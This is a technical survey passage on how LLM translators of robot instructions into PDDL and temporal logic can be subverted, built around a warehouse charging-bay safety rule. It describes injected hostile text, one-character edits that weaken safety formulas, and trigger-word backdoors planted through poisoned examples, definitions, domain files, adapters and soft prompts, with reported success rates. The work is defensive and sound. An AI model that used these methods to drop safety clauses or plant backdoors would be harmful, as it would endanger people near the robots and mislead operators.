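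Text from outside the operator's message makes the sorting harder. Tantakoun and colleagues describe one system that builds the initial state from what a robot sees, and another in which the model uses retrieved documents to write emergency plans. In such systems, the model needs facts from the outside text but has to avoid taking goals from it.

### Requests that PDDL cannot express

Balyo and colleagues measured how often models get goals right without an attacker, testing six models from 2025 on 90 plain-language goals in eight domains. Four domains (Rovers, Barman, Woodworking and Parking) came from the International Planning Competition. The others imitated video games: two real-time strategy games, a first-person shooter and a city-building adventure. Employees of the researchers' company wrote the goals, and most came from people who had never modelled anything in PDDL.

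Half of the 90 goals had a correct PDDL translation. For the other 45, the correct answer was that the goal could not be expressed in PDDL. In the table, a false positive is a PDDL goal written for an inexpressible request, and a false negative is a failure to write a PDDL goal for an expressible request.

| Model | Correct | False positives (of 45) | False negatives (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
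| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |

The percentages imply 33 wrong answers out of 540. Of these, 18 were false positives, nine were false negatives, and one had invalid syntax. In the remaining cases, about five, a model wrote a valid goal with the wrong meaning for an expressible request. On these tasks, the models were much more likely to translate a request they should have refused than to mistranslate one they could express. The models differed by at most three answers, too few to rank them, and newer models may do better.

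All of the inexpressible requests came from the game domains, so the competition domains provide no evidence about refusals. The scoring was also lenient, because any reply that the goal could not be modelled counted as correct, regardless of the reason given.

False positives matter for the warehouse because the bay rule cannot be expressed in this setting. "Never enter the charging bay while a person is in it" applies to the whole journey, and these models could write only a goal clause. A model given the full crate instruction should therefore refuse. If it wrote `(and (at crate1 dockB) (closed gate1))` instead, the goal would be plausible but would omit the safety rule without warning, even with no hostile text involved. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) found with its CoPE benchmark that constraints in general are hard for models to formalise.

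An earlier version of the prompt led to many more false positives. Balyo and colleagues reduced them by listing reasons a goal might be inexpressible: the formalism, the domain's predicates or the available objects may not allow it, or the request may be too ambiguous. The model can then report that it can't express a request instead of writing the nearest goal it can, and the user learns that something is missing. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) uses a related instruction, telling the model to express goals only with the predicates it has been given. Both measures restrict an attacker to the domain's vocabulary.

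But all the edits to the crate goal stay within that vocabulary. `(at crate2 exit)` is as easy to express as `(at crate1 dockB)`, and the option doesn't check who requested the goal. It is even less able to detect a deleted condition, since a shorter goal is always expressible if the longer one was.

The option also gives an attacker a simple way to stop the robot. The prompt requires a refusal whenever the goal "cannot be fully represented", so one inexpressible demand in a pasted message should block the whole delivery. The operator would at least see the refusal and a short explanation, which might point to the stray sentence. A translator could instead skip whatever it can't express and translate the rest, which would keep the deliveries going but would also omit the bay rule every time.

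## How can a small edit weaken a temporal-logic safety clause?

Unlike a PDDL goal, an LTL formula can contain the bay rule. The clause `G(p → ¬b)` means that at every moment, if a person is in the charging bay, the robot is not. To get the robot into an occupied bay, an attacker has to make the translator omit this clause or alter it, and changing a single character would be enough.

### When one formula is weaker than another

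A formula implies another if every sequence of states that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. An edit weakens a formula if the original implies the edited version but not vice versa. The edited formula then allows the robot to do everything the original allowed, and at least one thing it didn't. Programs can check implication between LTL formulas, but clauses this short are easy to check by hand, by arguing that the original implies the edited version and then finding one sequence that satisfies only the edited version.

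A single journey, with small variations, can serve as that sequence for all five edits below. Gate 1 stays closed throughout. At the first moment, the robot is at dock A and a person is in the bay. At the second, the robot is in the bay with the person. At the third, crate 1 is at dock B and the person is still in the bay. This last state repeats forever, because LTL formulas describe infinite sequences. Apart from c, which is always true, the propositions true at each moment are `{p}, {p, b}, {p, d}`. The original clause forbids this journey because of its second state.

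In the table, `a` stands for "the bay's warning light is on", and `k` again means that a supervisor has given clearance.

| Edit | New formula | Plain reading | Newly permitted sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause deleted | none | There is no rule about the bay | `{p}, {p, b}, {p, d}` |
| G replaced by F | `F(p → ¬b)` | At some moment, the robot and a person are not in the bay together | `{p}, {p, b}, {p, d}` |
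| Condition added to the guard | `G((p ∧ a) → ¬b)` | The robot keeps out whenever a person is in the bay and the light is on | `{p}, {p, b}, {p, d}`, with the light off |
| Exception added with W | `(p → ¬b) W k` | The rule applies until a supervisor gives clearance | `{p, k}, {p, b}, {p, d}` |
| "And" turned into "or" | `F(d ∧ c) ∨ G(p → ¬b)` | The robot makes the delivery or obeys the bay rule | `{p}, {p, b}, {p, d}` |

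The last row compares whole formulas, because the "and" in question joins the delivery to the safety clause.

In each case the original implies the new version. Any formula implies an empty requirement. A condition that holds at every moment also holds at some moment. A robot that keeps out whenever a person is in the bay also keeps out when a person is in the bay and the light is on. A formula with W is true if its left-hand side holds forever, which is what the original clause requires. A robot that makes the delivery and obeys the rule has done at least one of the two.

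`F(p → ¬b)` does not constrain the warehouse robot, though it still looks like a rule. The robot starts at dock A, so b is false at the first moment and the formula is already true, whatever the robot does next. The formula rules out only behaviour in which the robot shares the bay with a person at every moment, starting with the first.

How much the added guard weakens the clause depends on what `a` stands for. If a motion sensor turns the light on whenever somebody walks in, the clause works as before until the bulb fails. If staff have to switch the light on by hand, the clause protects only those who remember to do so.

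In the W version, one clearance ends the rule permanently, so a clearance on Monday would still let the robot drive through an occupied bay on Friday. A narrower exception is `G(p → (¬b ∨ k))`, which lets the robot join a person only while the clearance is in force. Putting the W inside the brackets gives a third formula, `G(p → (¬b W k))`. It is not a weakening, because once a person has entered the bay, the robot has to stay out until clearance even if the person leaves, which the original doesn't require. But it also lets the robot join a person at a moment of clearance, which the original never allows.

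Under the "or" version, the synthesiser can either send the robot through the occupied bay or leave it parked for ever, since a parked robot doesn't break the rule about the bay.

Whether an edit weakens a formula also depends on its position in the formula. The bay rule can also be written as `G ¬(p ∧ b)`. Changing "and" to "or" gives `G ¬(p ∨ b)`, which is stronger because it requires both the robot and all people to stay out of the bay always. Negation reverses the effect of strengthening or weakening the part inside it, and an arrow does the same to its left-hand side. Suppose the rule also covered forklifts (q), as `G((p ∨ q) → ¬b)`. Changing "or" to "and" would weaken it, because the robot would have to keep out only when a person and a forklift were both there. *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (2026) lists this change among common mistakes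 in propositional logic, which has the same connectives as LTL but no temporal operators.

### Reversing the rule

Dropping the negation sign gives `G(p → b)`, which requires the robot to be in the bay whenever a person is there. This is about as harmful as an edit can get, but the new clause is neither weaker nor stronger than the original, because neither formula implies the other. If the person stays in the bay for ever and the robot stays out, the sequence `{p}, {p}, …` satisfies the original and violates the new clause. If both stay in the bay for ever, the sequence `{p, b}, {p, b}, …` violates the original and satisfies the new clause.

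A check that looked only for weakening would therefore miss the reversed clause. A better safety check tests whether the new formula still implies the original clause. The reversed clause and all five edits in the table fail this test. A formula that passes permits nothing the original clause forbids, although it could still be too strict to be useful.

This mistake also happens without an attacker. *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* includes a table of 24 wrong formulas. Nine had lost the negation, with `Y₁ → ¬Y₂` becoming `Y₁ → Y₂`, and four others had the two sides of the arrow swapped.

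### Thresholds and time windows

In STL, changing one number can be enough. With δ again standing for the distance to the nearest person, the robustness of the rule "always stay at least c metres from people" over a window of T seconds is:

ρ = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of (δ(t) − c)

Suppose the robot's closest approach is 0.5 m, 120 seconds into the run, and that it stays at least 2.4 m from everyone during the first 30 seconds, coming exactly that close once. The same run then gets three different scores:

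| Rule | Smallest distance in the window | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| `G_[0,300](δ ≥ 1.0)` | 0.5 m | −0.5 (broken) |
| `G_[0,300](δ ≥ 0.2)` | 0.5 m | +0.3 (satisfied) |
| `G_[0,30](δ ≥ 1.0)` | 2.4 m | +1.4 (satisfied) |

Both edits weaken the clause, because a robot that always stays at least 1.0 m away also stays at least 0.2 m away, and a robot that obeys a rule for 300 seconds obeys it for the first 30. If loading the crate takes 40 seconds, the shortened rule expires before the robot starts driving. With F, a longer window weakens the formula. Changing `F_[0,120] d` to `F_[0,1200] d` gives the robot twenty minutes for the delivery instead of two.

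Lowering the threshold can also change what the robot tries to do. Torshizi and colleagues' controller steers towards higher robustness, and the robustness of a conjunction is the lowest of its parts' values. Suppose the robot is 0.5 m from a person and its current, unreached goal has a value of −0.1. With a threshold of 1.0 m, the distance rule has the lowest value, −0.5, so the controller raises robustness by moving the robot away from the person. With a threshold of 0.2 m, the distance rule's value is +0.3 and the goal has the lowest value, so the controller raises robustness by moving the robot towards the goal, even if that takes it a little closer to the person.

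The monitor wouldn't trigger replanning either, because the edited rule still has a positive margin. The logs would record the robot passing a person with a margin of 0.3 m.

### Clauses that never apply

`G((p ∧ a) → ¬b)` holds in every run in which the warning light never comes on, including runs where the robot drives into an occupied bay. A clause that holds only because its condition never arises is vacuous and does not restrict what the robot does. Schuppan (2012), in *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution*, describes part of a specification as vacuous in a system if any other formula could replace it and the specification would still hold. If the light is broken and never comes on, for example, b could replace ¬b and the clause would still hold.

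The special case in which a condition never becomes true is called antecedent failure, which *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces to work by Beatty and Bryant in 1994. To test for it, *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) builds a second formula stating that the condition never happens, here `G ¬(p ∧ a)`, and calls a run vacuous if it satisfies that formula.

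Such a test needs a model of the warehouse or a record of its runs, because the formula doesn't show that the light is broken. An attacker could also change a grounding without editing the formula. If p refers to a sensor that nobody has connected, `G(p → ¬b)` is written correctly but never forbids b.

Robustness values can make a vacuous clause look especially safe. Torshizi and colleagues define the robustness of "if φ then ψ" as the larger of the robustness of ψ and the negated robustness of φ. Suppose an edit turns the distance rule into `G_[0,300]((v ≥ 5) → (δ ≥ 1.0))`, so that it applies only at speeds of at least 5 metres per second, and the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second. The robustness of the speed condition, v − 5, is then never above −4, so the clause scores at least +4 at every moment, even if the robot is touching somebody. The original rule would score −1.0 in that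 case.

A rule can be vacuous even if nobody has tampered with it. The original bay rule is vacuous on any day when nobody enters the bay. By Schuppan's definition, it is also vacuous for the safest available controller, which always takes the corridor, because if the robot never enters the bay, the rule holds whatever p is. A vacuity warning is therefore a useful prompt to ask why the clause never applies. The worrying answer is that its condition can't arise even when a person is in danger.

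### Similar text, different meaning

When looking for these edits, counting the characters that differ between the old and new formulas gives very little information about the change in meaning. The table gives the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn `G(p → ¬b)`, which has seven characters without spaces, into each of four other formulas.

| Formula | Characters changed | Compared with the original |
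|---|---|---|
| `F(p → ¬b)` | 1 | Weaker, with no force in the warehouse |
| `G(p → b)` | 1 | Reversed; neither weaker nor stronger |
| `G(b → ¬p)` | 2 | Logically equivalent |
| `¬F(p ∧ b)` | 4 | Logically equivalent |

The two harmless rewordings change more characters than the two dangerous edits. In STL, deleting a single zero cuts the window from 300 to 30 seconds.

Results from translators show the same problem. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) had a model turn requirements for service robots and other machines into 72 queries for UPPAAL, a verification tool. UPPAAL could compile 69, but only 25 exactly matched the text of the reference query. A language model acting as judge accepted another 31 as having the same meaning, which raised the accuracy from 34.7% to 77.8%.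 The judge's instructions allowed for minor differences in simulation time bounds, so a judge with similar instructions might accept a shortened safety window.

Chen and colleagues score STL translations as either right or wrong because a minor difference in a formula can severely change its meaning. They also see drawbacks in measuring similarity by matching tokens. Right-or-wrong scoring avoids giving a dangerous formula credit for sharing tokens with the correct one, but it gives the same mark to a formula that is slightly too strict and one with no safety clause. To measure an attack, researchers would also need to know which clauses became weaker.

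### The same errors without an attacker

Translators make many of these edits on their own. None of the studies below included an attacker, so the claim that an attacker could use hostile text to cause the same edits is only an inference from the attacks on other robots.

Omission is a common error. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six models to translate 15 software requirements five times each. They judged about a quarter of the 450 formulas wrong. Of these, 32 left out part of the requirement, 23 could be true while the system violated the requirement, and 18 lacked a temporal operator. Some formulas had more than one error. One requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk and everyone else only to listen. The models often kept one half and dropped the other. A translator might similarly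 keep the delivery and drop the bay rule.

Omissions can also happen before anyone writes a formula. When Tagliaferro and colleagues had the model list the requirements in a description, it missed 28 of the 71 in their reference list. In one of the three scenarios, the missed requirements included limits on battery charge and human fatigue.

A scope error puts an operator or a bracket in the wrong place. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a translator on technical requirements and found that 71.6% of its wrong translations were neither contradictory nor trivially true. Of the 100 such translations they examined by hand, 41 had the wrong scope, 28 confused operators such as U and W, and 17 had the wrong propositions. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) also found that scope was the main remaining difficulty in a related logic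 that describes what groups of agents can bring about.

A missing pair of brackets could cause a scope error in the bay rule. Under the usual convention, G applies only to what immediately follows it, so `G p → ¬b` means `(G p) → ¬b`. This requires the robot to be out of the bay at the first moment only if a person is in the bay at every moment. The robot starts at dock A, so the formula is true at once and places no limit on the rest of the journey. The original clause implies this formula, so the change is another weakening. Even examples written for translators can omit these brackets. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) uses a prompt that translates "every request r is eventually followed by a grant g" as `G r -> F g`, which has the wrong meaning under that convention.

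In the operator errors that Quansah and Bonnah describe, the model most often wrote W or a related operator, release, where the reference had U. Changing `¬b U k` to `¬b W k` weakens the clause by removing the guarantee that clearance will come. This is fairly harmless for the person in the bay, because the robot still has to stay out until clearance comes.

Other honest errors make a formula stronger. The tool that Cosler and colleagues built once translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as `G(a & b)`. The same mistake in the bay rule would give `G(p ∧ ¬b)`, which requires a person to be in the bay at every moment. No controller could guarantee that, so the robot would probably never start. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o treated "unless" as a plain negation in a requirement for an aircraft's navigation system and left out the `U` operator.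 The same error in "stay out of the bay unless a supervisor has given clearance" might produce `G(¬k → ¬b)`. This is stricter than `¬b W k`, because the robot would need clearance at every moment it spent in the bay.

For STL, *ReasonSTL* (2026) sorted 75 wrong formulas from GPT-5.4 into overlapping groups. Thirty contained an event operator that the requirement didn't call for, such as one for a signal that starts to rise. Errors in numbers or units appeared in 26, and 26 had problems with ambiguous signal names. A unit error can produce the same formula as a deliberate change of threshold. If a translator converts "100 cm" to 0.1 m, the distance rule becomes much weaker, but if it converts "20 cm" to 20 m, the rule may halt the robot.

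Accidental translation errors can strengthen a rule as well as weaken it, so their rates are a poor estimate of what an attacker could achieve. An attacker would want only errors that weaken or reverse the rule, and could try different texts until one worked.

Safety rules may be especially exposed because they often take a form that models translate poorly. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, the models did well on requirements with a clear trigger and response, and worse on those about permission, exclusion or different roles. The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of its translations were correct, and four of the six models failed all five times. A typical wrong formula required the override to be available when neither condition held, but did not restrict it when one did.

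The warehouse equivalent is "the robot may use the bay except while a person is in it". Let u mean that the robot may use the bay. The translation should be `G(p → ¬u)`, but the models' mistake would give `G(¬p → u)`. When a person is in the bay, ¬p is false, so the second formula is true whether or not the robot may use the bay. Newcomb and Ochoa warn that such formulas can look plausible at first, and they recommend checking every implication by hand.

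## What if the examples, retrieved definitions or domain file are poisoned?

Some of the material a translator depends on stays in place between requests. Tampering with it, which security researchers call poisoning, can affect every translation that uses it, whereas a single mistranslated bay rule endangers people during one job. The attacker may need access only once, and the robot can later drive into the occupied bay even though the operator's instruction contains no hostile text.

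In the warehouse, an attacker could poison the worked examples in the prompt, the definitions and maps that give names their meaning, or the planner's domain file. No published study appears to have poisoned a translator's examples or definitions and scored the resulting formulas. The closest experiments attacked systems that output program code, action lists or robot commands in JSON, a structured text format, instead of formal specifications.

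### Poisoned examples

A translator tends to copy the patterns that its few-shot examples share. *Extracting Formal Specifications from Documents Using LLMs for Automated Testing* (2025) puts one example in its prompt template as a guide for converting sentences into temporal logic. *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning* (2023) translates in the opposite direction, from PDDL to English, and reuses the same 11 examples for every domain. One of them has a different order from the rest, to keep the model from inferring that the order must always match, so the designers evidently expected a single example to affect the model's output.

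An attacker could edit the warehouse examples so that, whenever an instruction contains the word "urgent", the formula includes the delivery but omits the safety rule. The translator could learn to do the same. The usual crate instruction would still become `F(d ∧ c) ∧ G(p → ¬b)`, but the same instruction marked "urgent" would become `F(d ∧ c)`. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The word that activates it is called the trigger, and an honest operator could use it without knowing its effect.

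Some translators choose new examples for each request. *LTLGuard* searches a store of 137 sentence-formula pairs for the ones most similar to the requirement and adds them to the prompt. The store uses numbered placeholders instead of names, so one pair for "never atom_2 while atom_1" could serve both the bay rule and a rule about forklifts at a gate. If that pair had F (eventually) where it should have G (always), the formulas for both rules could require them to hold only at some moment instead of at all times.

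The small models in *LTLGuard* rely heavily on these examples. On 70 requirements, adding retrieval to a version that already restricted output to grammatically valid formulas raised the share of correct formulas from 50% to 76% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 16% to 60% for Phi-3-mini. On a separate benchmark of 36 hard cases, Qwen's accuracy fell from 75% to 50% when the developers removed the 15 stored examples that matched test cases in structure.

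The developers also changed the formula in one stored example, and the translator's output changed with it. The input sentence, "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", is ambiguous. With a correct, near-identical example in the store, the translator wrote `G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c)`. Without that example, it wrote `G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c)`, which is weaker because it requires c only after moments when both a and b are false. This was a test of ambiguity with no attacker involved, but an attacker with write access could change or remove examples in the same way.

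To find a poisoned example, a reviewer would have to compare each formula in the example store with its sentence. This should expose the "urgent" examples, because each pairs a sentence containing a safety rule with a formula that lacks that rule. It works less well for ambiguous sentences, where both formulas are defensible.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, tested how far poisoned examples can steer a robot. In the main experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote short programs for a simulated household robot, a simulated robot arm and several image tasks. Its prompt typically contained eight examples, half of them poisoned. The attacker also controlled a function in the software library and could place an object in the robot's surroundings. If an instruction contained a trigger word, the model wrote a program that called the function,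 and the function misbehaved once the camera detected the object.

The attack succeeded in 82.5% of the household cases, 83.3% of the robot-arm cases and 87–93% of the image cases. Without triggers, the robot arm's accuracy fell only from 66.7% to 63.3%. The household robot's success rate fell from 18% to 16%, but such a low starting rate makes it a poor test of whether an attack leaves normal work intact. On a commercial self-driving vehicle in a closed test zone, the poisoned programs caused collisions with cardboard boxes in eight of ten runs with the trigger object present and in none without it. The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the examples. On one image task, it succeeded 90.5% of the time with automatically refined examples, but only 20.6% with examples picked at random.

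Five Python developers then reviewed 20 of the poisoned programs and flagged none. The programs' visible logic was correct, and the harmful code was inside the function, which the developers could not open. When Liu and colleagues showed them that code, they caught 65%, taking an average of 15.4 minutes per check.

A translator that writes only a formula has no such function to call, so any damage from poisoned examples alone would have to appear in the formula, where a reader could see it. But each atomic proposition in a formula hides something similar, because the formula shows only the proposition's name.

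### Retrieved definitions and maps

Translators often ground names in a separate step, as *GinSign* (2025) describes, and may use a map, a table of names or a retrieved definition to do so. An attacker who changes one entry can redirect every instruction that uses the name:

| Changed entry | Effect on the crate job |
|---|---|
| "Dock B" refers to the exit | The robot delivers crate 1 to the exit |
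| "Gate 1" refers to gate 2 | The robot may leave gate 1 open |
| "Charging bay" refers to a storeroom | The robot may drive through the occupied bay |

The formula is the same in all three cases, so comparing it with a reference formula would not reveal the change. The storeroom entry is especially deceptive because the rule still protects people from the robot, but only in a room the robot may never visit.

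Definitions can also accumulate over time. In *Handling Open-Vocabulary Constructs in Formalizing Specifications*, Hasan, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) built a translator with a lexicon that starts empty. When the translator mistranslates an unfamiliar term, an expert adds an entry linking it to the correct formal expression, and the translator can retrieve that entry for later sentences. On 100 statements about a network file system, the lexicon raised GPT-4's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on unfamiliar terms from 48% to 77%.

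The translator could reuse a wrong entry just as easily. Suppose an entry links "enter the charging bay" to the proposition "the robot is connected to the charger". The bay rule would then have the right structure and a plausible proposition, but it would allow the robot to drive through the occupied bay as long as it doesn't plug in. The error might also be intermittent, and so harder to trace, because models sometimes ignore relevant entries. In the 25 of a smaller model's worst translations that Hasan and colleagues examined, this caused about 23% of the errors on unfamiliar terms.

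Deleting an entry from the name list could be as harmful as changing one. Schön and colleagues' algorithm builds a formula level by level, choosing each symbol from a fixed list of operators and the propositions named in the instruction. Its input contains no examples, so an attacker has none to poison. But if the algorithm finds no named proposition, it returns "true", a formula that permits everything. If an attacker deleted the entries for the robot being in the charging bay and for people being there, a rule about the bay submitted on its own could become "true".

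Research on poisoned retrieval has covered other kinds of system. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoors that exploit a model's reasoning, describes an attack that plants documents in a knowledge base. The documents imitate the system's style of reasoning, which makes the model more likely to accept the false information in them. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024) lists injected knowledge as one of three ways to attack language models that make decisions for vehicles and robots. Poisoning a translator's definitions might take less work, because the attacker would need only one wrong link between a phrase and a proposition, without an argument to support it.

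A reviewer would have to trace each name in the formula to a region on the map or a sensor, then check that region or sensor in the warehouse. A simple test for places is to send the robot to "the charging bay" while the bay is empty and see where it stops. False sensor readings at run time are a separate problem.

### Tampered domain files

A tampered domain file can lead to an unsafe plan even if the translation is perfect. In the table, the goal is always `(and (at crate1 dockB) (closed gate1))`, a person is in the bay, and the correct plan has six steps.

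| Change to the domain file | False assumption in the plan | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Driving into the bay no longer requires it to be free of people | The robot may use the occupied bay | 4 steps, through the occupied bay |
| `load` gains the effect `(not (at person1 bay))` | Loading a crate makes the person leave | 4 steps, through the occupied bay |
| `unload` gains the effect `(closed gate1)` | Unloading a crate closes gate 1 | 5 steps; gate 1 stays open |

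Removing the precondition matters only if the domain relies on it to enforce the bay rule. An `always` rule in the problem file would still keep the robot out. But the false effect on `load` defeats the `always` rule too, because the planner checks that rule against the states it predicts, and in those states the person has left the bay before the robot arrives. The robot can therefore drive towards someone who is still in the bay even when the goal, the rule and the initial state are all correct.

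A false effect on `load` would put people at risk in any delivery routed through the bay, whichever operator requested it. Improving the translator would not help, because the risk would remain even if an expert had written the goal by hand. If the language model also writes the domain and the system saves it for later tasks, one successful injection could leave a false effect in place long after the hostile text is gone.

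Balyo and colleagues include the domain file, which the planner also reads, in the language model's prompt. A PDDL parser skips comments, but the language model reads them, so a hostile comment could alter the goal without directly affecting the planner. Removing comments before adding the file to the prompt would prevent this, although the model might lose explanations that help it choose the right predicates.

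To catch these changes, a reviewer would have to compare the action definitions with what the robot can really do. Comparing the file with its last approved version is quicker, since the false effect on `load` would show up as one new line.

### Backdoors in trained parameters

The operators of a translator may also adapt a general model to their task by downloading or training extra parameters. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, studied a poisoned LoRA adapter, a small file of trained parameters added to an existing model. The attacker controlled only the adapter's training, which used about 500 clean and 300 poisoned examples. Four models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters each converted driving instructions into JSON commands for a simulated robot and a small robot car. The attacker wanted the robot to turn left whenever an instruction contained the trigger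 phrase, regardless of what else the instruction said.

This worked in about 83% of cases on average. The models still followed over 93% of instructions without the trigger, compared with nearly 100% before the poisoning. When the attacker poisoned only an intermediate step, in which the model restated the instruction in plain language, the attack failed because the final commands generally still followed the original instruction. A two-step translator might get similar protection if its second step receives the original instruction as well as the first step's output. With only that output, the second step would have no way to correct the error.

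As a defence, Xie and Wei-Kocsis had a second model compare each command with the instruction. The attack's success rate fell to about 20%, but the response time rose from under one second to eight or nine. That delay could be acceptable for a translator that writes one formula per task. However, detecting a missing clause in a formula is probably harder than detecting a command to turn left when the instruction was to drive forward.

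*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) poisoned a soft prompt, a set of trained numbers that accompanies every request to an otherwise unchanged model. The attacker either supplied the training data or tampered with the training. Seven open models wrote lists of actions for household tasks. When the request contained a trigger word, they produced 97–100% of the intended harmful steps. A real robot arm controlled by a poisoned planner also carried out a harmful plan with toy props.

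The paper's "clean data accuracy" of at least 99.4% measures only whether harmful steps were absent, so a planner that harmlessly failed every task would score 100%. Task success in a simulator is better evidence that the attack could go unnoticed. For the five models tested this way, average success without triggers was about 2 to 7 percentage points higher with the poisoned soft prompt than with a clean one. The difference varied widely between tasks, though. Llama-2-7B's success at reading a book fell from 91% to 70%, while its success at watching television rose from 5% to 51%.

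Adapters and soft prompts consist of numbers, so a reviewer can't read them like an example or a domain file. The reviewer would have to inspect the training data, find out who did the training, and test the resulting model.

### Which controls would help?

A digital signature lets the robot verify that a file hasn't changed since someone approved it. In the warehouse, it would catch a false effect that an attacker added to `load` after approval, but not one that was already in the file when the approver signed it. It would also help little against the attacker that Xie and Wei-Kocsis describe, who publishes a poisoned adapter for others to download, because the publisher's signature would be genuine.

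Signatures also have to cover everything that gives a formula its meaning. The developers who missed the backdoor in Liu and colleagues' test were reading correct programs that called a harmful function. Signing the warehouse's examples but not its map would leave a similar gap. If the system records which examples, definitions, map, domain file and adapter it used for each formula, with their version numbers, the staff can work out after an attack which jobs a poisoned entry affected and restore an earlier version.

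Fixed name tables suit a warehouse, where the docks, gates and rooms rarely change. If the translator can choose only from approved names with approved locations, nobody can insert a new definition of "charging bay" through a document in the retrieval store. But Hasan and colleagues built their lexicon because even experts couldn't list in advance every term needed for a network file system. An open-ended task may also need terms added later. A fixed table is also a valuable target, since one wrong location affects every formula that uses the name.

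Regression tests run known instructions after every change and compare the results with approved answers. They should catch broad damage, such as a stored example that turns every "never" rule into one with F. Tests for domain files need to include the hazard, because all three changes in the domain-file table shorten the six-step plan when a person is in the bay, but none changes the plan when the bay is empty.

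Backdoors are harder to test for because they are meant to stay inactive without their triggers, but some activate by accident. In the main experiments by Liu and colleagues, 7–11% of programs generated from instructions without a trigger word still contained the harmful function call. At a rate of 7%, the chance that 50 independent tests would produce at least one such program is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%, although the tests would also have to recognise the call as harmful. Al Nahian and colleagues achieved much lower rates. With Llama-3.1-8B, harmful steps appeared for about 0.2% of clean requests, so 50 tests would have only about a 10% chance of producing one.

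Adding varied words to the test instructions should improve the odds of finding a backdoor. On a small robot vehicle, two words close in meaning to the triggers but absent from the poisoned examples also activated Liu and colleagues' backdoor, 75% and 85% of the time. A tester might therefore find a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger. In the warehouse, the staff could add words such as "urgent", "quickly" and "tonight" to the crate instruction and check that the translation still includes `G(p → ¬b)`.

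Trying to outnumber or filter out the poisoned examples worked less well. When Liu and colleagues added up to eight clean examples to the prompt, the attack's success rate fell only from 95.2% to 80.6%. A program that selected the most relevant examples still chose many poisoned ones, and the attack succeeded 87.6% of the time. A filter for suspicious words found the trigger in only two of 20 prompts, probably because the triggers were ordinary words for the task.

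These results favour keeping poisoned entries out of the store. The most direct way is to limit who can write to it, but this is difficult when the translator learns from its users. *LTLGuard* describes an earlier translator that adds user-corrected translations to its examples. A hostile operator could plant a bad example in such a system by "correcting" a good formula, and an honest operator could do the same by mistake. The system could apply each new entry only to the current request until a second person approves it. This would reduce the savings from reusing corrections, which Hasan and colleagues estimate could be up to 24–33% of experts' effort on temporal-logic translations. A warehouse could limit the loss by requiring approval only for entries that affect safety clauses, places or gates, and letting operators add harmless synonyms for crates without approval.

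## How often do rewording and hostile text change the output?

Even if a warehouse operator approves every example, map and domain file, the translator may still respond badly when the wording of an instruction changes. Checking for this requires three separate tests, because new wording should sometimes change the formula and sometimes not.

The first test rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. "Keep out of the charging bay whenever somebody is in it" should give a formula logically equivalent to the original bay rule. In the second test, an operator with authority asks for something new, such as also taking crate 2 to the exit, and the translator should add `F e` to the formula. The third test puts the same request on a crate label, where it comes from a stranger, so the formula should not change.

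The last two tests need to be interpreted together, because a translator could resist every label by ignoring all additions, including the operator's, or obey the operator by following every request, including those on labels. Steinberg and Gal found this trade-off in robots that choose actions directly, where the instruction to distrust audio also suppressed most responses to genuine hazards.

### Scoring a translation

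Equivalence accuracy is the share of inputs for which the translator's formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula, meaning a trusted formula that serves as the answer key. For N inputs xᵢ with reference formulas φᵢ and translations T(xᵢ), it is

accuracy = (number of i for which T(xᵢ) ≡ φᵢ) / N

People choose the reference that a program can check an output against for equivalence, and some sentences have more than one reasonable reading. On the 36 hard cases in *LTLGuard*, accepting other plausible readings raised the score from 50% to 63.9% in the test without the matching stored examples.

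Consistency measures how far the translations of several rewordings agree with one another, and it needs no reference. One way to compute it is to take the largest group of equivalent formulas and divide its size by the number of wordings. The result says nothing about correctness, as two imaginary translators show:

| Wording | Translator A | Translator B |
|---|---|---|
| "Never be in the charging bay while a person is there" | `G(p → ¬b)` | `F(p → ¬b)` |
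| "Keep out of the charging bay whenever somebody is in it" | `G(p → ¬b)` | `F(p → ¬b)` |
| "The charging bay is off limits while people are inside" | `G ¬b` | `F(p → ¬b)` |
| Consistency | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Equivalence accuracy | 2/3 | 0/3 |

Translator B is perfectly consistent, but its formula places no limit on a robot that starts at dock A. Translator A's odd answer keeps the robot out of the bay even when the bay is empty, which is inconvenient but protects people.

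Safety-clause retention captures that difference by measuring the share of the reference formula's safety clauses that the translation still implies. Translator A retains the bay rule in all three cases, because `G ¬b` implies `G(p → ¬b)`, and translator B retains it in none. A self-contradictory formula implies everything and would score 100%, so a study has to count such formulas separately.

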